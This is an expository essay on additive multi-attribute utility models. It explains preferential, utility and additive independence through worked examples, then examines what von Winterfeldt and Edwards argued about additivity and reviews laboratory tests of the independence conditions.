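# Context-dependent attribute tradeoffs, and von Winterfeldt and Edwards on additive multi-attribute utility

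## What an additive model assumes about tradeoffs

Multi-attribute utility theory is the branch of decision analysis that deals with choices among options, such as flats, job offers or medical treatments, that differ in several attributes. Its standard tool, the additive model, scores an option on each attribute and adds the scores. Economists and psychologists worked out the theory behind this addition in the early 1960s, and decision analysts soon adopted it to help people choose. Adding is right only if the rate at which a person would trade one attribute for another stays the same when the option's other attributes change. Later writers often say that this condition rarely holds in practice, citing the 1986 textbook *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research*, by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. The definitions matter because several related conditions have similar names, and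 evidence against one may not be evidence against another.

### Attributes, tradeoffs and two kinds of function

An attribute is a feature that differs between options and matters to the person choosing. In *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (multiple criteria decision making), Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003) describe a consultant choosing an office to rent based on commuting time, the share of clients living nearby, office services, floor area and rent. A tradeoff is how much of one attribute a person would give up for a stated gain in another. One office is 20 minutes from the consultant's home and has 70 per cent of the clients nearby. The consultant would accept a 25-minute commute if that share rose to 78 per cent, so a gain of eight percentage points makes up for five more minutes of commuting. When a person gives up money, the tradeoff is a willingness to pay. The consultant would pay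 roughly $250 a month more for an office with telephone and fax than for one with no facilities.

An option x = (x₁, …, xₙ) has level x₁ on the first attribute, x₂ on the second, and so on. A value function v assigns a number to each option so that v(x) ≥ v(y) exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all, or taking their logarithms if they are all positive, gives an equally good value function.

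A utility function must rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. It assigns a number to each outcome and ranks gambles by the expected value of those numbers, which is their average weighted by probability. Taking logarithms of the numbers would preserve the order of the sure outcomes but could change the order of the gambles, so an analyst may change only the zero point and the unit.

The additive value function has the form

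v(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ λᵢvᵢ(xᵢ).

Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of attribute i to 1 at the best, and the weights λᵢ are positive and sum to one. The weight λᵢ therefore measures the value of moving from the worst to the best level of attribute i, relative to making the same move on the other attributes. It does not measure importance in the abstract, and Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a critical mistake to set weights by asking which attribute matters more.

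An additive model is attractive because it needs few numbers. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, describe a company that buys hard drives and cares about ten attributes besides price, from rotation speed to payment terms. The levels they list combine into 437,400 possible contracts, but an additive model needs only 38 numbers, one for each level of each attribute.

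### Preferential independence

Suppose two options share the same levels on some attributes. In an additive model the shared terms stand on both sides of the comparison and cancel, so it cannot matter what the shared levels are. That is the assumption about tradeoffs, and it has a formal statement. Split the attributes into a set I and the remainder. Let x and y be two packages of levels for the attributes in I, let z and w be two packages of levels for the remainder, and read ≽ as "is at least as good as". The set I is preferentially independent of the remainder if

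(y, z) ≽ (x, z) for some z implies (y, w) ≽ (x, w) for every w.

A set of attributes I is preferentially independent of the other attributes if a person's preferences over the attributes in I do not change when the fixed levels of the others change. The attributes are mutually preferentially independent if every subset of them is preferentially independent of the rest.

For a set I of two attributes, the definition requires the tradeoff between them to be the same whatever the levels of the other attributes, but allows it to vary with the levels of the two being traded. The consultant may ask for more clients in return for five minutes when the commute is already an hour than when it is ten minutes. An additive model allows this because the curve v₁ can steepen, but it does not allow the number of clients asked for to depend on the floor area. In an additive model, the marginal rate of substitution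 between attributes i and j, which is the rate at which a person would exchange small amounts of them, is λᵢvᵢ′(xᵢ) / λⱼvⱼ′(xⱼ), and this does not depend on any third attribute.

Some preferences violate even the most basic form of independence, because how a person ranks the options for one attribute depends on another attribute. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish, for example, has no fixed ranking of wines. For most attributes in practical decisions, the ranking is fixed. A buyer prefers a lower price, a longer warranty and a faster drive whatever the rest of the offer is. Engel and Wellman call this first-order preferential independence, because it concerns one attribute at a time, and they find it natural in many settings.

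Preferring more of every attribute is far from enough to justify an additive model. *Homotheticity and Separability* (2023), a set of microeconomics lecture notes, gives the value function v = (x₁ + x₂)(x₂ + x₃), which rises with each of its three attributes. When x₂ is 0, a person with this value function prefers four units each of x₁ and x₃ (4 × 4 = 16) to one unit of x₁ and twelve of x₃ (1 × 12 = 12). When x₂ is 1, the preference reverses, because the first package gives 5 × 5 = 25 and the second gives 2 × 13 = 26. No additive function can reproduce this ranking, because the rate of exchange between x₁ and x₃ is (x₂ + x₃)/(x₁ + x₂), which changes with x₂.

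### A disk drive that no additive model fits

The same failure can arise from quite ordinary preferences. Take a buyer for whom four disk drives have the following worth in money.

| | Slow | Fast | Extra worth of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100 | $120 | $20 |
| Large | $180 | $240 | $60 |

The buyer picks the drive whose worth minus price is greatest. The pattern is reasonable because, as Engel and Wellman remark of a similar buyer, fast access matters more when there is a lot of data to access.

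Suppose a buyer is choosing between a slow drive at $100 and a fast one at $140. If both are small, the slow drive is worth exactly its price to the buyer and the fast one is worth $20 less than its price, so the buyer takes the slow drive. If both are large, the slow drive is worth $80 more than its price and the fast one $100 more, so the buyer takes the fast drive. The buyer's preference between the same two combinations of speed and price depends on size, so speed and price together are not preferentially independent of size.

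So no additive function of size, speed and price can represent this buyer's preferences. To prove this, suppose v = a(size) + b(speed) + c(price).

- For a small drive the buyer is indifferent between slow at $100 and fast at $120, so b(slow) + c(100) = b(fast) + c(120).
- For a large drive the buyer is indifferent between slow at $100 and fast at $160, so b(slow) + c(100) = b(fast) + c(160).
- Hence c(120) = c(160), and a buyer with this value function would not mind paying $40 more for the same drive.

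Bending the curves does not help, because the argument never used their shape.

The argument relies on both comparisons starting from the same price, because the four worths alone would not rule out an additive model. Suppose an observer knew only that the buyer is indifferent between buying nothing and buying each drive at exactly its worth. An additive model could fit this by assigning 2 points for a large drive, 1 point for a fast one, and a price penalty of 0 at $100, 1 at $120, 2 at $180 and 3 at $240. Every drive then nets zero points, the same as buying nothing. In this model, speed commands a larger premium on the large drive because that drive is more expensive, and an extra dollar adds less to the penalty at high prices.

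Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, consider a doctor weighing job offers by salary, location and prestige. They point out that under mutual preferential independence, the doctor's willingness to pay for a better location may depend on the salary but not on the prestige. So to show that willingness to pay shifts with another attribute, an investigator has to compare cases at the same level of money or establish that the level of money makes no difference.

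### When independence is enough

Cancelling common terms shows that an additive value function requires mutual preferential independence. The less obvious and much more useful converse is that, with three or more attributes and some technical conditions, mutual preferential independence guarantees that an additive value function exists.

Debreu gave the first general proof in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) slightly strengthens the theorem. It assumes that the levels of each attribute have no gaps, like the points of an interval, and that at least three attributes are essential, meaning that changing them sometimes affects preference. Under these assumptions, a continuous additive value function exists if and only if preferences are complete (the person can compare any two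 options), transitive, continuous and independent. *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, replaces continuity with two algebraic conditions. Restricted solvability requires that if one level of an attribute makes an option at least as good as a rival and another level makes it no better than the rival, then some level makes the two exactly equal. The Archimedean condition requires that a series of equal steps in value eventually passes any given level, so that no level is infinitely better than another. Wakker shows that the algebraic version covers more cases. He also warns that conditions such as continuity, which have no observable content on their own, can acquire some when combined with the other conditions.

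Gorman (1968) reduced the number of independence conditions an analyst has to establish. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, restates the result: if two overlapping sets of attributes are each preferentially independent of their complements, then so are their union, their intersection and the part of each set outside the other. Ten attributes have 1,022 subsets, excluding the empty set and the full set, but establishing independence for nine overlapping pairs (first and second, second and third, and so on) implies it for all of them.

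Bouyssou and Pirlot sketch a proof that stable tradeoffs yield an additive value function. They start from a reference option and choose some improvement on the first attribute as the unit. They then find the improvement on the second attribute that the person would accept in exchange for it, neither gaining nor losing. That improvement also counts as one unit. They repeat the exchange from the new level to find the next unit, until each attribute has a scale of equal steps. Solvability ensures that the matching levels exist, and the Archimedean condition ensures that the steps reach every level.

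It remains to check that the steps really add. Write (2, 1, 0) for an option two steps up on the first attribute, one step up on the second and at the reference level on the third. Additivity requires the person to be indifferent between any two options with the same total number of steps. Up to a total of two, that follows from the way the scales were built. At a total of three it requires indifference between (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), which the construction does not supply directly. The third attribute closes the gap:

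- One step on the second attribute trades for one step on the third, and the level of the first does not matter, so (2, 1, 0) is as good as (2, 0, 1).
- Two steps on the first trade for one step on each of the first and second, and the level of the third does not matter, so (2, 0, 1) is as good as (1, 1, 1).
- By the same two moves with the first and second attributes exchanged, (1, 2, 0) is as good as (0, 2, 1), and that is as good as (1, 1, 1).

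Both options match (1, 1, 1), so they match each other. The same argument works for larger totals and, with ever finer steps, for the levels in between.

With only two attributes, this argument fails because it needs a third. Independence also rules out very little, since the only subsets left to test are single attributes, and anyone who always wants more of both passes. *Homotheticity and Separability* gives the example v = x₁ + x₂ ln(2 + x₁), which rises with both attributes but cannot be rescaled into a sum. The two-attribute case therefore needs the Thomsen condition, which states directly what the third attribute would otherwise guarantee. It is named after Thomsen, whose geometrical result on families of parallel lines was Debreu's starting point. The condition says that if (x₁, x₂) is as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must be as good as (z₁, y₂).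 Given independence and the technical conditions, an additive value function of two attributes exists exactly when this holds.

Attributes with few levels raise a different difficulty, since the steps on one may never exactly match the steps on another. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options, with three levels on each of two attributes, that satisfies independence and the Thomsen condition but has no additive representation. The disk drives have only two sizes and two speeds, but the proof about them still holds because it relied on independence being necessary for an additive representation, which is true without any technical conditions.

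### Interactions that disappear and tradeoffs that do not

Two attributes interact, or depart from additivity, on a given scale when together they are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. The disk drives show an interaction in dollars because speed adds $20 to the value of a small drive and $60 to that of a large one. If price plays no part and we only want the buyer's ranking of the four drives, we can replace 100, 120, 180 and 240 with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but speed now adds one point to either size, so the interaction was due to the scale. Once price is among the attributes the buyer trades, no change of scale can remove the interaction, because a buyer choosing between a slow drive at $100 and a fast one at $140 will choose the slow one if both are small and the fast one if both are large.

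Smith and Dyer give an example with three attributes that interact strongly, yet an additive model still ranks the outcomes correctly. They value a life by q × l^0.5 × u(c), where q is the quality of health from 0 to 1, l is the number of years lived and u(c) is a positive, increasing function of yearly consumption. If u(c) is 1, raising q from 0.5 to 1 adds one unit of value to a life of 4 years and two units to a life of 16, so better health adds more value to a longer life. Taking logarithms turns the function into ln q + 0.5 ln l + ln u(c), a sum that ranks lives in the same order. The same improvement in health then adds ln 2 at any length of life. In either form, the tradeoff between two attributes doesn't depend on the third. For example, the number of years a person would give up for better health is the same at every level of consumption.

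Let φ be any increasing transformation with a positive slope. Here vᵢ is the derivative of v with respect to attribute i, and vᵢⱼ is the cross-derivative, the amount by which the effect of i changes as j rises. The cross-derivative of φ(v) is φ″vᵢvⱼ + φ′vᵢⱼ, and a suitable φ can sometimes make it zero everywhere. The rate of exchange between i and j is φ′vᵢ / φ′vⱼ, where φ′ cancels, so it is the same under every such transformation. Whether a tradeoff changes with a third attribute is therefore a fact about the person's preferences, while an interaction depends partly on the numerical scale chosen for v.

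If people rate options from 0 to 100 and the ratings show an interaction, an additive value function may still rank the options correctly. The scale matters more when its differences are supposed to measure strength of preference, because additivity on that scale then also requires difference independence. It also matters more when the scale is money and money is one of the things being traded. If willingness to pay differs between two cases with the same starting level of money, the tradeoff has changed.

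### Gambles

In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) introduced one of the stronger conditions that apply under risk, which he called utility independence. A set of attributes is utility independent when preferences over gambles on those attributes do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a sure outcome is a gamble with a probability of one, but the converse is not true.

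Additive independence, which older papers call marginality, is an even stronger condition. It requires preferences over gambles to depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on how the attributes occur together. For example, one coin toss might offer either a good salary in a good city or a bad salary in a bad city, while a second offers either a good salary in a bad city or a bad salary in a good city. Both tosses give an even chance of the good salary and an even chance of the good city, so additive independence requires indifference between them. Many people would choose the second toss because it guarantees either a good salary or a good city. Their utility function cannot be additive, since a utility function is a sum of single-attribute terms exactly when additive independence holds.

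Such people may still have stable tradeoffs. For example, someone might score sure outcomes by adding up points on three attributes, v = v₁ + v₂ + v₃, and have a utility for gambles equal to the square root of v. With the third attribute at zero, an even chance of one point on both of the first two attributes or nothing on either has an expected utility of 0.71. An even chance of one point on only the first or one point on only the second has an expected utility of 1, so additive independence fails.

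Utility independence also fails. Suppose this person is offered a choice between a coin toss for 0 or 4 points on the first attribute and 1 point for certain. When the other attributes are at zero, both options have an expected utility of 1, and the person is indifferent. When the others total 5 points, the toss has an expected utility of about 2.62 and the sure point about 2.45, so the person prefers the toss. Yet one point on any attribute still makes up for the loss of one point on any other, whatever the level of the third, so an additive value function correctly describes every choice among sure outcomes.

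von Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, drew the line in the same place, treating the additive model for sure outcomes and the additive model for gambles as separate models, because a function that orders the first correctly need not order the second. Nor is the square-root example a curiosity. Abbas and Sun (2015), in *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence*, derived the general form of utility functions that keep tradeoffs stable in this sense, given that utility rises with each attribute when the others are at their best, and additive utility is only one member of the family. An experiment in which people violate additive or utility independence thus counts against an additive utility function. To count against an additive value function, it would have to show the same people changing their tradeoffs among sure outcomes.

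## What von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued

One of the strongest statements that independence fails comes from research on auctions. In a procurement auction, suppliers compete on warranty, delivery time and other terms as well as price, and many designs assume that the buyer's valuation is additive. Engel and Wellman describe a design by Parkes and Kalagnanam in which every level of every attribute has its own price, and a contract costs the sum of those prices less a discount. They object that additive designs assume mutual preferential independence over all the attributes, including money, and that this "sweeping condition rarely holds in practice". They cite von Winterfeldt and Edwards's *Decision Analysis and Behavioral Research* (1986) in support, but don't say which part of the book, which has just over 600 pages, they are relying on.

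Including money makes the condition strict. Auction theorists usually write the value of a deal as u(θ) − p, where θ is the contract, u(θ) is its worth to the buyer in dollars and p is the price. A dollar then counts the same at every price, so independence requires a faster drive to be worth the same extra sum whatever its size or warranty. A buyer who sees a strong warranty as a substitute for high reliability violates this requirement, because they will pay less for one when the other is already good. Elsewhere in the article, Engel and Wellman make the milder claim that interdependencies among "natural attributes" are "quite common".

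### How other writers use the book

Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, cite the book for a different purpose, as guidance for analysts who want to add scores properly. They warn that criteria which are not genuinely independent can be "a serious trap for the unwary analyst", and list the book among four works that explain how to check whether an additive form is appropriate. They also cite it for direct ratio estimation, a rating procedure in which the most valuable project scores 100 and managers judge what fraction of its value each of the others has.

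Smith and Dyer recommend the book for its account of measurable value functions, whose differences represent strength of preference. Their example of a doctor with several job offers comes from the book. An analyst asks the doctor to rank five cities and then score them. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. Moving from Boston to San Francisco adds 40 points and moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago adds 15, so she considers the first move the bigger improvement. Some economists distrust such judgments because no real or hypothetical choice corresponds to them. Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare two improvements like this, he would ask what the question meant. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards discuss these kinds of criticisms and the replies to them.

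Measurable value also requires a stronger kind of independence. An analyst who scores each attribute separately and then adds the scores is assuming mutual preferential independence, difference independence, and a further condition that ties judgments of strength to ordinary preferences. Smith and Dyer use their formula for the value of a life, q × l^0.5 × u(c), to show how this can go wrong. The formula becomes a sum when the analyst takes logarithms. If the analyst asks for the quality of health, q, halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, because value rises in proportion to q. But the logarithmic scale is the right one for adding, and its midpoint is about 0.447. A person with these preferences and 50 years to live would give up 40 of those years to move from 0.2 to 0.447, and also 40 to move from 0.447 to 1.

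Adding up the natural answers misranks lives whatever weights the analyst chooses. At a given level of consumption, this person is indifferent between 36 years at quality 0.4, 16 years at 0.6 and 9 years at 0.8, because quality times the square root of years is the same for all three (0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4 = 0.8 × 3). The two steps in quality are equal, so a sum could rate the three lives equally only if the two losses of years were also equal on the scale for years. But that scale follows the square root of years, so the drop from 36 years to 16 is twice the drop from 16 to 9.

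These writers use the book for the conditions that justify an additive model and for ways of measuring value that suit one. Neither use shows that the book is an attack on such models, and without a page reference, the words "rarely holds in practice" are best credited to Engel and Wellman. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards's other work gives a clearer idea of what they thought.

### Edwards's case for adding anyway

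Ten years before the book, *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making* (Edwards, 1976) set out the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART), which scores attributes separately and adds the results. Edwards published the method in a journal the following year. The analyst first settles whose values count, what the decision is and which options are available, and then lists the attributes. Edwards thought eight attributes were plenty and fifteen too many. The person whose values count ranks the attributes by importance, gives the least important a 10 and rates the others in proportion, so an attribute twice as important gets a 20. The analyst rescales these weights to total 100, scores each option from 0 to 100 on every attribute and takes the weighted average. With weights of 20, 40 and 40, an option that scores 50, 80 and 70 has a total of 70.

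People using SMART don't have to say how much of one attribute would make up for a loss of another. Edwards left these questions out because, in his experience, judgments about imaginary options were unreliable and did not represent people's real preferences. He also found that they bored untrained decision-makers into rejecting the whole exercise or accepting whatever answers the sequence of questions suggested. But an analyst would compare imaginary options to find out whether tradeoffs are stable, so a method that avoids such comparisons needs some other argument for adding the attributes' values.

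Edwards argued that adding is a good approximation. He called the condition behind the weighted average value independence, and described it as "a strong assumption, not easily satisfied". Engel and Wellman cite the book for a similar verdict. But Edwards immediately added that, given even modest measurement errors, quite large departures from value independence make little difference to the totals and even less to the ranking.

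Edwards thought that assuming value independence was very unlikely to cause trouble when an attribute is conditionally monotonic, meaning that more of it is always better, or always worse, whatever the levels of the other attributes. Capacity and speed meet this test for the disk-drive buyer, who always wants more of both, even though the value of speed depends on capacity. Edwards saw strong reasons to replace the person's value curves with straight lines for such attributes, because the resulting totals typically correlated above 0.99 with totals from the true curves. He pointed analysts to more complicated models when value independence was unacceptable even as an approximation.

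Edwards thought overlap between attributes was a trickier problem. One of his examples was the commission that decides on building permits along the coast near Los Angeles. A development that serves more people usually brings more traffic, and a commissioner may care about both. Suppose the two always rise together, on the same scale, and the commissioner gives them equal weights, one counting in favour and the other against. They then cancel, and every development gets the same combined score on the two attributes. Edwards advised merging them into one attribute, the number of people served, judged with the traffic in mind. The overlap comes from the developments on offer, so it can occur even when the commissioner's values are independent.

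Edwards also admitted that assuming value independence when it does not hold becomes less satisfactory as the correlation between scores on different attributes becomes more negative. Such correlations arise when someone must pick a single option. Options that are worse on every attribute have already been eliminated, so the serious contenders tend to be strong on one attribute and weak on another. He wrote that he knew of no detailed study of the size of the effect.

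### Which claims the authors held

Someone who cites von Winterfeldt and Edwards on independence could mean that independence often fails for attributes as people first list them, that an analyst can usually restore it by choosing better attributes, or that additive models often give good answers even without it. These claims are compatible, but they lead to different advice.

Edwards believed that independence often fails. John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, wrote that most choice situations are "non-additive, risky, or both". That includes situations that are only risky, so the remark doesn't show how many are non-additive. Von Winterfeldt (1976) had already tested the independence conditions for gambles in the laboratory, in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*.

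How far this supports Engel and Wellman depends on which kind of independence Edwards meant. He defined value independence, roughly, to mean that how strongly a person prefers one level of an attribute to another does not depend on the other attributes, which is difference independence. He added that a multiplicative rule assumes it too, but that cannot be right on this wording, because when scores multiply, an improvement in one is worth more if the others are high. Difference independence can fail while every tradeoff stays stable, as it does for the person who values lives by q × l^0.5 × u(c). So Edwards's remark does not show that mutual preferential independence is rare.

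The two conditions coincide in an auction because Engel and Wellman measure strength of preference in dollars, and a dollar counts the same at every price. The disk-drive buyer therefore violates both. Edwards's doubts apply to auctions too, although "not easily satisfied" is weaker than "rarely holds".

There is much less evidence that von Winterfeldt and Edwards expected better attributes to restore independence in most cases. Edwards did tell analysts to restate, combine and drop goals, but he wanted to keep the list short and avoid double counting. Merging two attributes would also capture any interaction between them in a single score, but he did not mention this benefit. Morton and Fasolo come closer to the idea when they write of analysts who fail to "develop" independent criteria, since the word suggests that criteria can be designed. An auctioneer has less freedom to redesign attributes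 than an analyst advising one buyer, because the attributes are contract terms and suppliers have to know exactly what they are pricing.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards supported additive models as approximations. John and Edwards judged that more complicated models are "often not worth the effort". They also thought that models for outcomes that are certain approximate risky preferences well, citing von Winterfeldt and Edwards among other reports.

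Edwards continued to use an additive model after the book. In *SMARTS and SMARTER*, Edwards and Barron (1994) corrected how SMART set weights. In SMART, people judged the importance of each attribute. In SMARTS, they judge the value of a swing from the attribute's worst level to its best, and in SMARTER they only rank those swings. Both versions still add the weighted scores.

von Winterfeldt's later advice left more to the analyst's judgment. He and Keeney contributed a chapter, *Practical Value Models*, to Edwards, Miles and von Winterfeldt's *Advances in Decision Analysis* (2007). Keeney and von Winterfeldt argue that the right model depends on the decision, the purpose of the model, the time available and the quality of the value judgments that people can supply. They accept simplifications and approximations where these are appropriate, and they treat the question of whether a model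 should be additive as one of several practical choices.

*Learning and recovering value functions*, a research report from the 1980s, found "virtually no hard experimental data" on the relative validity of different model forms and ways of eliciting values. It was difficult to find a correct answer to compare the results against, so the study first taught people an additive or multiplicative value function and then tried to recover it from their judgments.

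### The disagreement over approximation

Engel and Wellman disagree with Edwards more about the consequences of independence failing than about whether it fails. They fear that an additive function may not adequately approximate the buyer's preferences when attributes interact. The four disk drives show how both sides can be partly right. The least-squares additive fit to the buyer's values of $100, $120, $180 and $240 gives $90, $130, $190 and $230. It ranks the drives correctly, misses each value by only $10, and correlates 0.98 with the true values.

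But this model values speed at $40 on either size. If a fast small drive costs $30 more than a slow one, a buyer who follows the model buys the fast one and pays $30 for speed worth $20. If a fast large drive costs $50 more, the buyer chooses the slow one and passes up speed worth $60. A high correlation across all the drives therefore does not guarantee the right choice between two close offers.

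A competitive auction tends to produce close offers, and the buyer normally accepts only one. Edwards expected the approximation to be least satisfactory in this situation. Two years later, John and Edwards reported a proof by McClelland that attributes are highly negatively correlated once only undominated options remain. An option is undominated if no other option is better on one attribute and at least as good on the rest. John and Edwards used the result to argue that analysts cannot safely give every attribute the same weight, and continued to recommend additive models.

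## Laboratory tests of independence

By the mid-1970s psychologists had often compared scores from additive models with people's own ratings of the same options, and the two usually correlated above 0.8. But a high correlation is weak evidence of independence. The best additive fit to the four disk drives correlates 0.98 with the buyer's true values, even though the buyer's tradeoff between speed and price depends on size. A few experimenters tested the independence conditions directly. Some changed one attribute and checked whether preferences over the others changed with it. Others offered pairs of gambles that anyone with an additive utility function would value equally. Most of these tests used gambles, so they are better evidence about utility functions than about tradeoffs among sure outcomes.

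### Sure outcomes and gambles compared

In 1967 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to name selling prices for cigarettes and candy, both as sure bundles and as prizes in gambles. Von Winterfeldt reviewed the results in 1976 and reported that an additive model described the prices of the sure bundles very well. The prices of the gambles implied either that people's subjective probabilities did not sum to one or that people valued the goods differently under risk. Von Winterfeldt pointed out that a non-additive utility function could make people value the goods differently under risk without violating expected utility. He also suspected that asking for selling prices had led people to add up dollar amounts, which would make the sure bundles look additive even if people's preferences were not.

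His own 1971 experiment used apartments that differed in distance from campus and in transport. People's preferences among apartments offered with certainty supported an additive model. He then tested additive independence with pairs of gambles that gave the same chances on each attribute, but people systematically preferred one gamble to the other.

Delbeke and Fauville (1974) tested additive independence in three experiments. People first evaluated sure outcomes and then chose between paired gambles over them. The outcomes included holidays, described by destination and means of travel, and jobs, described by type of work and salary. Some choices violated additive independence even where the evaluations of sure outcomes were additive, though von Winterfeldt thought the experiments used too few people and outcomes for firm conclusions.

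These results match the earlier example of someone who adds points for sure outcomes but takes the square root of the total when gambling. They are weaker evidence on whether tradeoffs are stable under certainty, because an apartment described by two attributes has no third attribute that could change the tradeoff between them.

*Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (Fischer, 1972) did not find the same contrast between certainty and risk. Von Winterfeldt summarised it as a study of used cars in which utilities under risk departed significantly from additivity. Fischer's own report describes one experiment with hypothetical compact cars and a second, with job offers, that formally tested additivity.

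Ten engineering and business students judged 27 job offers, which combined three salaries, three cities and three kinds of work. Some rated the offers as sure things first and then judged them under risk, and the others did the tasks in the reverse order. For the risky judgments, each student imagined turning down an offer for a chance at the best job on the list, but having to take the worst job if that failed. The student stated what chance of getting the best job would make accepting and refusing the offer equally attractive.

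In Fischer's study of hypothetical job offers, the separate effects of salary, city and work accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation that the attributes produced in the sure ratings, and 98.8 per cent in the utilities judged under risk. Each set contained one statistically significant interaction, but both were tiny. Fischer had expected much larger departures from additivity under risk. In a casual survey, most people had preferred a coin toss between $5,000 with a rusty hubcap and $10 with a new Volvo to one between $5,000 with the Volvo and $10 with the hubcap. He warned that real job offers might have given a different result.

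Percentages like these make an additive model look better than it is, as the high correlation for the disk drives did. Fischer also pooled his students in this analysis, so opposite interactions in different students could have cancelled out. His result therefore doesn't establish that each student had an additive utility function. But it weakens the generalisation that additivity holds for sure outcomes and fails for gambles. That generalisation rests mainly on the apartment study and on Delbeke and Fauville.

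A later study shows why a good fit cannot replace a test of the conditions. Corstjens and Gautschi (1983), in *Conjoint Analysis*, looked for the rule, such as x + y + z or x(y + z), by which people combine three attributes. They did this both by testing the axioms behind each rule and by fitting the rules to the data, and the two methods gave a number of conflicting answers.

### Gambles for gasoline and ground beef

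Von Winterfeldt's 1976 experiment tested the conditions that govern gambles separately. Eighteen students and staff at the University of Southern California judged even-chance gambles for gasoline and ground beef. He played out some of the gambles afterwards, and the largest prizes were $20, 10 pounds of beef and 16 gallons of gasoline. He chose these goods as a compromise between things nearly everyone agrees on, such as which seats in a football stadium are best, and things hardly anyone agrees on, such as the best mixture of coffee, milk and sugar. He would have learned little about preferences in general from either extreme.

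The design had two stages, which he called match and check. Suppose a coin toss pays 16 gallons of gasoline on heads and nothing on tails. In the first stage, a person names the sure amount of gasoline that would be just as good, say 6 gallons. In the second stage, the experimenter adds the same amount of beef, perhaps 5 pounds, to the sure amount and to both outcomes of the gamble, then asks which option the person now prefers. Someone whose preferences over gasoline gambles don't depend on beef should still be indifferent. When the amount of beef is constant, as here, the check tests utility independence.

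The test of additive independence started with two equally good gambles. Nobody had to state the match, because a coin toss that gives 16 gallons on heads is obviously as good as one that gives 16 gallons on tails. Von Winterfeldt then added a "context row" of beef to both gambles. The row (0 5), for example, means no beef on heads and 5 pounds on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced gamble | 16 gallons, no beef | No gasoline, 5 pounds |
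| Unbalanced gamble | Nothing | 16 gallons, 5 pounds |

Both gambles give an even chance of the gasoline and an even chance of the beef, so an additive utility function makes them equal.

Other checks tested expected utility itself. A person might match 10 pounds of beef with some amount of gasoline, both for certain. The beef then became the prize for heads in one gamble, and the gasoline became the prize for heads in another. Both gambles had the same prize for tails. Under expected utility, that shared prize cannot affect which gamble the person prefers, whether or not utility is additive across attributes.

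There were five matches with nine contexts each, making 45 checks, and everyone went through them twice. For every check, people chose a gamble, rated the strength of their preference and put a cash value on each gamble.

### A preference for balance

People were almost always indifferent between the two coin tosses for gasoline when the amount of beef was the same on heads and tails, but most responses favoured the balanced gamble when the amount of beef differed.

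| Beef on heads and tails (pounds) | Preferred balanced | Indifferent | Preferred unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 and 10 | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| 0 and 10 | 81% | 8% | 11% |
| 5 and 0 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 and 5 | 53% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 and 0 | 78% | 19% | 3% |

The preference was weakest when one side of the coin gave 5 pounds of beef and the other 10, perhaps because even the worst outcome then included some beef. This aversion to unbalanced combinations of outcomes is usually called multivariate risk aversion, a term von Winterfeldt took from a 1975 article by Richard.

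People said they wanted to win something whichever way the coin fell. They kept their preferences even after von Winterfeldt pointed out that the chances of winning each good were identical. The cash values from 15 of the 18 people followed the same pattern. One exception was a man who called all 90 of his checks ties. He had worked out how the gambles were constructed and thought the stakes were too small to matter. When von Winterfeldt multiplied every amount by ten in a later session, the man preferred balanced gambles, as most of the others did.

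This is good evidence against an additive utility function, at least for goods like these. It doesn't mean that beef adds less to a sure bundle once a person has gasoline. If that were the cause, the people whose cash values for sure bundles departed most from a simple sum should also have cared most about balance, but the correlation was −0.03. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a modest link. Some goods would push preferences the other way. Von Winterfeldt gave the example of shoes, where most people would rather toss a coin for a pair or nothing than for the left shoe or the right.

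The evidence against utility independence was weaker. As the constant amount of beef rose, people's preferences shifted from the gasoline gamble towards the sure gasoline. A similar trend appeared for beef gambles as the constant amount of gasoline rose. Only the largest shift for the beef gambles was statistically significant, and von Winterfeldt did not reject utility independence. A utility function that multiplies terms for the separate attributes therefore remained a candidate, although an additive one did not.

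### The matched-amount bias

A different problem affected every check that used an amount people had named themselves. They tended to prefer the gamble containing that amount. In the checks built on sure gasoline, 67 per cent of responses favoured the sure side and 11 per cent the toss. For beef, the figures were 67 and 16 per cent. Responses in the checks built on sure bundles similarly favoured the named amount of gasoline.

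Failures of independence cannot explain this bias. In one of the gasoline checks, the context row contained no beef, so the choice repeated the original match. Yet 80 per cent of responses favoured the sure gasoline over a toss that the same people had earlier judged equally good.

Von Winterfeldt considered two explanations. People may have started from the average payoff of the toss and adjusted too little for their dislike of risk, so they named too high a sure amount. But this predicts the opposite bias in people who enjoy risk. Alternatively, people may settle a near tie by choosing the side that is better on the attribute they care about more. Everyone found gasoline more useful than beef, which fits the matches between bundles, and certainty may have been the more important attribute in the other matches. He thought neither explanation was conclusive. In interviews, several people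 blamed their original matches, while others said they had compared the later gambles element by element and reached a different answer.

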